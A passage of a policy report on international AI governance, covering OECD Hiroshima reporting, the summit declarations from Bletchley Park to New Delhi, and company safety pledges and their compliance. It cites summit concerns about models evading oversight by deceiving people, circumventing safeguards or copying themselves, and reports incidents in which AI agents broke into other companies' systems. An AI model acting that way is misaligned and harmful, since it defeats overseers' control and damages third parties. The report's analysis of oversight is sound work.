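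Supporters of the process value it mainly as a common reporting format. A company that sells AI in Japan, Canada and Germany faces different rules and customers in each country, but one public report can answer many of the questions that come up in all three. Salesforce, which has filed twice, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that this reduces fragmentation. Business customers can also use the reports to compare suppliers.

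The French organisation CeSIA tested part of this argument by comparing the new questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Ségerie and Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80 per cent of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 per cent align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, or a little under half of all the questions. A company that already complies with EU law can therefore reuse much of its evidence in its Hiroshima report, but the report does not replace what the EU requires.

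Critics object that companies decide whether to file and what to reveal, and that no auditor checks their reports. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any of the risks it faces or explaining how it mitigates them. The paper calls the second version an improvement, but argues that reporting systems should require companies to link each risk to the measures that address it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies should say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found.

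Companies have resisted close comparison. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*. They feared that scores would discourage companies from taking part and turn the reports into a contest. The worry is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But without scores or audits, a careful developer gains little advantage over a careless one that writes well, and has less reason to file.

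Bogen and colleagues would like governments to take the reports into account when they buy or fund AI. Even without a new law, this would give companies like Meta and xAI a commercial reason to file reports. It would also give every company a stronger reason to exaggerate, so the OECD or someone else would have to start checking the answers.

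## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Seven rich democracies and the EU wrote the Hiroshima code. The AI summits, which the UK started in November 2023, have included many more governments, including China's, along with the heads of leading AI companies. Governments have issued at least one declaration at each of the four summits so far, none of which is binding. At Bletchley Park and in Seoul, they described severe dangers from frontier models. In Paris and New Delhi, they wrote mostly about access to AI, economic growth and sustainability, and far more countries signed than at the first two summits.

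| Text | Signatories | EU | US | UK | China | Gravest risk described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Models that help to make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight |
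| Paris Statement (February 2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No | Yes | Harm to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unspecified "potential security aspects" |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The first summit was small, with about a hundred participants, and dealt mainly with frontier models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says that the risks of these models are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. It raises concerns about deliberate misuse and about models accidentally escaping human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The US and China both signed the declaration.

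The Bletchley Declaration's promises were much weaker than its warnings. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous abilities, and no government committed to requiring this. The declaration gave political backing to research on frontier safety, and an international scientific report and a network of AI safety institutes followed.

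In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, one of two main texts that governments issued there. The Seoul Declaration treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Asia Business Daily reported that the South Korean president's office presented the declaration as a step up from Bletchley Park because leaders, rather than ministers, had agreed to it. But the group was much smaller than the one at Bletchley Park and did not include China's leader.

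Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) describes the dangers more exactly than any other summit text. The ministers recognised a severe risk if a model could meaningfully help a non-state group to develop, produce, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and another if a model could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. China did not sign this text either.

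The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless developers took precautions. They stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, though Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this as setting red lines. If they had succeeded, governments would have had a common answer on when a model is too dangerous to release, which the Hiroshima code leaves open. The Paris Statement does not mention thresholds. That left the matter largely to the AI companies, 16 of which had promised in Seoul to set their own.

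### The Paris Statement and the two refusals

France held the AI Action Summit, which India co-hosted. The summit produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the list of signatories. The statement lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, the future of work, and AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet". The practical results were an incubator for AI projects in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

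The signed statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the first two summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to keep working on transparency. They did not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

All 27 EU member states signed the non-binding text in Paris, as did the EU itself. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation approved the EU's endorsement in a vote that opened on 5 February and closed the following evening. The EU took six months over Pax Silica, which was also non-binding. China signed the Paris text, but the US and the UK did not. Neither did four other countries that had signed at Bletchley Park: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

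The US gave no formal reason for refusing, as the Law Gazette noted, but Vice-President JD Vance addressed the summit that day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance, 2025). He argued that restricting AI now would protect the companies already on top and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, and that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. He criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers data protection and whose costs, he said, had led some small firms to block EU users. He said the US wanted international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

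This explains the administration's dislike of European regulation, but it explains the refusal to sign less well, because the Paris Statement proposes no regulation of AI models. The statement's support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and its long discussion of inclusion and inequality may have mattered more. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusivity contributed to the refusal. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) also notes that Vance warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments, apparently meaning China, which was about to be listed as a signatory.

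The UK had almost the opposite complaint. It agreed with much of the statement but thought it too vague and too weak on security. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". At the summit, the UK signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. A spokesman for the prime minister denied that the government was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025).

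The UK had reason to be disappointed, since it had founded the summits to deal with frontier risks and the Paris statement barely addressed them. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he found it difficult to tell exactly what the government disagreed with in the statement. A year later the UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention national security and is no clearer on global governance. This time the US endorsed it too. That doesn't prove the UK followed the US in Paris, but the UK's stated reason for not signing there is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

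### What the New Delhi Declaration commits anyone to

The US endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which commits its signatories to almost nothing. The declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven "chakras", or pillars: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under each pillar the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" one or more projects, nearly all of which they describe as voluntary. The projects include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

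The project closest to safety is the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use. The paragraph on security also endorses "industry-led voluntary measures". Unlike the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul, this one does not mention frontier models, a change that IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* also points out. The closest it comes to a promise is that the signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, which is so vague that it is hard to see how a government could clearly break it.

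The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft that delegations received on 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration. The final version differs from the draft only in small points of grammar and spelling, so the leaders did not weaken the text at the last minute.

This helps explain why the US could endorse the declaration while rejecting global governance of AI. According to IAPS, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, used the summit to offer other countries "AI sovereignty" built on American chips and models. Nothing in the declaration prevented this offer. China also endorsed the declaration, but sent a smaller delegation than to Paris and made fewer announcements, possibly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

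Reported numbers of signatories differ because countries kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations when the declaration came out on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The ministry's list now has the EU, the International Fund for Agricultural Development and 90 countries, including Russia and Iran.

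### A series without a charter

The summits are not based on a treaty or charter and have no permanent secretariat. The host chooses the theme, drafts the declaration, sends the invitations and organises the event with its own officials. The series has no fixed name. The UK held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

The summits have no formal procedure for choosing a host. A Swiss minister expressed interest in hosting at the Paris summit. In January 2026 the Swiss government confirmed that it wanted to host the 2027 summit in Geneva and had the money to do so, but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss president announced Geneva as the venue in New Delhi in February. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global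 AI summit* (2026).

Informality has helped the series in some ways. A host can react quickly to new developments, and regular meetings give governments and companies a deadline. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford Martin School memo published shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) give the example of the companies that agreed in Seoul to present their risk management plans in Paris. They also warn that, while the first hosts knew a lot about advanced AI safety, later ones might know less.

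Each host is also free to drop what the previous one started. The clearest case is the threshold proposals from Seoul. Ministers had made them a joint aim, but no permanent staff was assigned to produce them, and France had other priorities for its summit.

### From safety to promotion?

The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* argues that the original idea of a safety summit became diluted as the focus moved to "action" and then to "impact". The summit texts support this. On Abbott and colleagues' scale of precision, they became more exact between Bletchley Park and Seoul and then much vaguer. Obligation and delegation remained almost absent throughout.

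Hosts have also used the summits to promote their own AI industries. IAPS notes that the Indian government announced more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion for technology ventures, continuing a trend from the Paris summit. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written during the New Delhi summit, describes the event as a monument to India's AI ambitions. Safety and security, which once defined the agenda, now had to compete with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely.

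Supporters of the change reply that the early agenda and guest list were too narrow. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the Paris text's move away from the earlier focus on safety, although they thought the summit had missed an opportunity overall. Countries like Ethiopia, Fiji and Bolivia had no part in the Bletchley Declaration but endorsed the one in New Delhi. For most of them, being able to afford AI is a more immediate concern than the risk that it might copy itself.

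The summits' attendance figures are not directly comparable, because New Delhi combined a diplomatic meeting with a huge public exhibition. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Alanoca and Okolo (2026), gives 600,000 recorded participants for New Delhi, just over 1,000 for Paris and 100 for Bletchley Park. Attending the New Delhi summit did not guarantee access to the main discussions. Alanoca and Okolo relay a complaint by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that civil society groups had no place in those discussions on the day the technology executives spoke. She made the point on the summit's only all-women panel, which was the last session of the last day and took place in a distant room. The summit's dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

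Participation widened more for governments and exhibition visitors than for independent critics. Alanoca and Okolo also object to the summits' loss of focus on safety and governance. They think concern for solidarity and AI's effects on society, which was never central to the summits, has now been pushed aside completely.

Governments also probably did not have to give up the language on severe risk to bring more countries in. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and India all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which has passages on weapons and on AI that evades oversight. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley Park. Agreement is harder among more countries, and Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) attributes the generic wording of the seven pillars to the need to satisfy 89 parties. But the severe risks had already been dropped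 from the Paris text, which far fewer countries signed. The new American administration's hostility to safety talk may have contributed, although the US did not sign that text. The hosts wrote the agendas, so their choices probably mattered at least as much.

The criticism of drift is therefore fair to the declarations but less fair to the summits as a whole, which also gave poorer countries a hearing on AI that they had not had before. Governments that wanted a text on loss of control could still write one elsewhere, as twenty of their leaders did in September 2026.

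### Proposals for reform

Chatham House would move substantive work from the summits to smaller expert or regional meetings, where it expects solutions to emerge and where ideas could be tested before a large summit takes them up. It still considers an imperfect summit better than none. Its main example of a smaller meeting is the scientist-led group, because such groups can build trust between rival governments. It admits that small meetings can reproduce the power inequalities of large ones, and that many efforts will fail without support from the US and China.

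The Oxford Martin group wants to create a smaller meeting inside the summit series instead. In July 2026 Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, looked back at the memo of January 2025 and concluded that the series had grown in scale but still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat. They renewed the case for its main recommendations, which the 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues sets out in detail:

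- **Two tracks of participation.** A core group would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. Membership could depend on a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its experts or its regulation. The leading AI companies would take part too, perhaps as observers. A second track, open to many more countries, would cover AI in the public interest, with an agenda set by the host.
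- **A lasting secretariat.** A small team would stay in place from one summit to the next and work alongside the host's own staff.
- **Technical meetings between summits.** Ministers and experts would discuss new developments, check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next summit.
- **Coordinated agendas.** The previous, current and next hosts would plan together. The core group would choose hosts from competing bids two years ahead.

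A secretariat and meetings between summits would directly address the failure over thresholds, because somebody would have had to report on the proposals before the Paris summit. These measures are also cheap, and a host would still have the final say over what its summit produces.

The two tracks are more contentious. They would keep discussion of frontier models from being crowded out, and the EU would qualify for the core group through its regulation even though it has few leading developers. But most of the countries that joined in New Delhi would be in the second track, with little say over the technology that worries or attracts them most. The companies would be more central to the talks than most governments. Two of the memo's thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would probably get a seat. A core group on advanced AI would also mean little without the US.

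### Geneva in 2027

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second makes safety a stated aim of a summit again, but it concerns how people use AI more than how companies build and test it. The Swiss plan does not mention frontier models, though the organisers want to leave room for new developments.

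The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to coordinate preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A series of preparatory events, Road to Geneva, is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, told the UN's AI dialogue in July that he wants the summit to address developing countries' access to AI and to make governance workable in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

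Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help design the agenda, and financial support for people who could not otherwise afford to attend a summit in one of the world's most expensive cities. The summits have no secretariat, but the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, says in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it will track governments' and companies' progress on commitments from past and future summits.

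## Safety promises made by AI companies to governments

AI companies have made three main sets of safety promises to governments since 2023, none of them legally binding. They made two to the White House, under President Biden in 2023 and President Trump in 2026. The other set came from the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to decide when their own frontier models would be too dangerous to release. Governments never settled that question at the summits. Companies have been fairly good at publishing documents and worse at anything that costs money, happens out of public view or might delay a release.

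| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Timing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, protect them from theft, report what they can and cannot do | From the day of signing until regulation covers the same issues | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | 16 at first, 20 by February 2025 | Set limits on severe risk and hold back models that exceed them | Publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Nobody in particular |
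| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (2026) | 6 | Set up internal controls and have them audited | Dates agreed in December 2026 | An auditor the company hires |

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul signatories were a varied group. Most of the best-known American developers joined, along with Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China, whose government did not sign the ministers' statement the next day. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company should:

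- set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it enough
- assess before release, and where appropriate before and during training, whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close
- explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one
- not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds
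- publish a safety framework covering all of this before the next summit, in France

Suppose a company sets a threshold at the ability to substantially help a novice make a known biological weapon. If tests suggest that a new model has this ability, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter protection of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Then it tests the model again. The company has promised not to release the model if testers can still get the dangerous help.

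A promise to hold back a model is much stronger than anything in the Hiroshima code, which sets no point at which a company should stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. It is expected to consult its home government about the thresholds only "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the commitments are fairly precise about procedure, but they do not define the acceptable level of risk or give an outside body the power to set it.

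Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report for the Seoul summit, welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Tech Monitor, 2024).

### What became of the frameworks

Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check, and many companies missed the deadline. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI had published only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

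The frameworks that did appear vary widely in quality. In late 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI scored those twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would accept or said clearly which AI abilities would make it pause development, although setting such thresholds was the main point of the Seoul promise. SaferAI's standard is demanding, and low scores don't prove that a company broke its word. But a company could have reached 52 per cent just by combining the best practices already in use at the others.

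Companies can also change their frameworks at any time, and some have loosened them. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the option to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It said it would announce any such change and make it only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready in advance. Its leaders argued that stopping would achieve little while competitors carried on.

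Both changes make one company's caution depend on what the others do, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. But under the Seoul promise, a company was supposed to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below the threshold, whatever its rivals were doing.

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They can change the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

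### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of breaking the Seoul promises is against Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without any safety information. It published a short model card (a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) three weeks later, and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. They objected to the delay and to the lack of detail about whether government bodies had tested the model.

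Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments. It had called the March version experimental and said it would publish full documentation when the model was generally available. The Seoul text helps Google's case, because companies promised to be open about their models' abilities and limits but did not say how soon after a release. The label "experimental" is still a weak defence, because anyone with a free account could use the model within days, and a dangerous ability would have done the same harm under any label. A deadline would have settled the dispute, which no official body was responsible for judging.

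### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The most detailed evidence on compliance concerns the eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments.

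In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

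The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The results for single indicators are more revealing:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
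| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens to understand AI | 0 |

Of all the commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 fits the scores they report for individual companies. The low scores are worrying because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's other safeguards.

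A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of action, and companies had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security might reasonably keep quiet about it. But at least one company had published something on every weight-security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

Some scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent for watermarking and similar techniques, but half of them made no models that generate sound or images and mostly got their points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

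The larger problem is that the study has no baseline. It measures what companies were doing at the end of 2024, so it cannot show how much of this they would have done without the pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before July 2023. The 53 per cent is better read as a measure of how closely companies' visible behaviour matched their promises than of what the promises achieved.

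### Early access for government testers

Several companies have also promised to let governments test their models before release. Four leading developers made the first such promise around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, when they agreed to give the UK's AI safety institute early access. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided it, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

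The US relied on written agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the American institute in 2024 that allowed it to examine their models directly, which is why they were the only two companies to score for sharing information with the government. The institute, now CAISI, has since added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are more useful than a general pledge because they name a tester and give it access to models. Their usefulness still depends on how much time and information the company provides, and on what happens to the results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point.

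Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made early government access to AI models a general policy. Developers of the most advanced models may give the government access for up to 30 days. Newsday (2026) describes this as a month before public release, but *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* (Clark, 2026) places the 30 days before release to "trusted partners", who may get a model earlier than the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also directs agencies to protect the government's own computer systems against attacks that use AI.

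An earlier draft of the order was much stricter and proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives argued a longer period would slow their releases. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could reduce America's technological lead.

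Some AI leaders worried, with some reason, that even the voluntary version could grow into an approval system. In the same month, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which "effectively took" them "off the market", according to Fortune (2026). It then worked with Anthropic to improve security before the models became available again. A company that knows the government can do this has a strong reason to volunteer for testing. The order itself requires nothing of developers, but the export controls were binding under existing law.

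The testing rules are also secret. In early August, the administration went through its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision baffling and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy too. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, especially those about weapons. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because outsiders cannot tell what a model had to pass and allied governments cannot easily compare the results with their own.

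### The accord of September 2026

The newest pledge came after OpenAI and Anthropic reported serious incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes these incidents and cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that September, in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

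On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The company signatories were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk of xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

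Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
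2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord's external auditor is an advance on the Seoul commitments, which made outside assessment optional, and on the Hiroshima reports, which nobody checked. But the auditor tests whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass. The four layers also include no promise to publish the auditor's findings. They contain no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a model, so the accord is weaker than the Seoul text on what a company must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

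Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. In the EU, by contrast, the same companies risk fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover for breaking the rules, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

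*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes two computer scientists at the University of Southern California who disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing, given the recent hacking incidents. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law "over time". Such a law seems unlikely soon, because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

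The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By the end of 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

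The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any standards for them to check, and each company will write its own standards. Still, it should be clear by February whether all six companies have hired an auditor. For most of the 2023 promises, no one could tell after five months whether companies had kept them.

### Why companies keep some promises and drop others

Companies keep promises that also help them sell. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models can do, since this is also advertising. Few could show that they had shared information with the government or set up a programme against insider threats, neither of which brings in customers.

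Vague wording makes promises easier to neglect. In 2023 companies committed "generally" to empowering their safety teams and protecting children, without saying what would count as success. Some promises also didn't fit the companies that made them. All the signatories made the same eight commitments, including one to guard model weights, which makes little sense for a company that mainly uses other developers' models.

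Size and resources probably matter as well. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41 per cent. The forum publishes guidance that helps its members keep their commitments, but these six were also the largest or most advanced developers, with the most staff and public scrutiny. Signing early does not seem to explain the difference, because Inflection, which was among the first seven signatories but did not belong to the forum, scored only 37 per cent.

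Promises that could delay a product are the hardest to keep, because a rival may release its own first. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives pushed for faster model testing without proper security checks, months before the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The same pressure led to the changes in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, although both companies made them openly.

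Companies do sometimes hold back models. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. Companies' legal risks had grown by then. OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". It is impossible to say how much of OpenAI's caution came from its promises and how much from the incident, the lawsuit and the threat of government action, but these pressures were new, while the Seoul commitment had been in place for more than two years.

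Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what companies must do and what evidence would prove they did it, assign different promises to different kinds of company, and require a public report within about six months. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks better pledges would not be enough, and that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. The September accord meets some of Wang and colleagues' recommendations, since it now has dates and an outside auditor. The six companies could improve it most simply by publishing what their auditors find.

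## Joint testing and joint scientific reports

A company's promise to test its models is more credible if someone outside the company can repeat the tests. Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes to do this, and ten institutes and similar offices compare their methods through the Network. More than a hundred scientists write a joint report on what advanced AI can do and what harm it might cause. Both projects grew out of the first two AI summits, and the US has since become less involved in both.

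### From Seoul to San Francisco

The UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They listed possible joint steps, such as exchanging information about models' abilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building tests.

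The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU. Kenya joined without signing the statement.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. The members "plan" to do each of these, mostly "as appropriate", so a member could do very little and still comply with the statement.

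The US was the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come from the foreign aid agency USAID, which the next administration closed. The network's members also agreed that risk assessments should be reproducible, but reproducing results turned out to be difficult even for simple tests.

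### Why "safety" left the name

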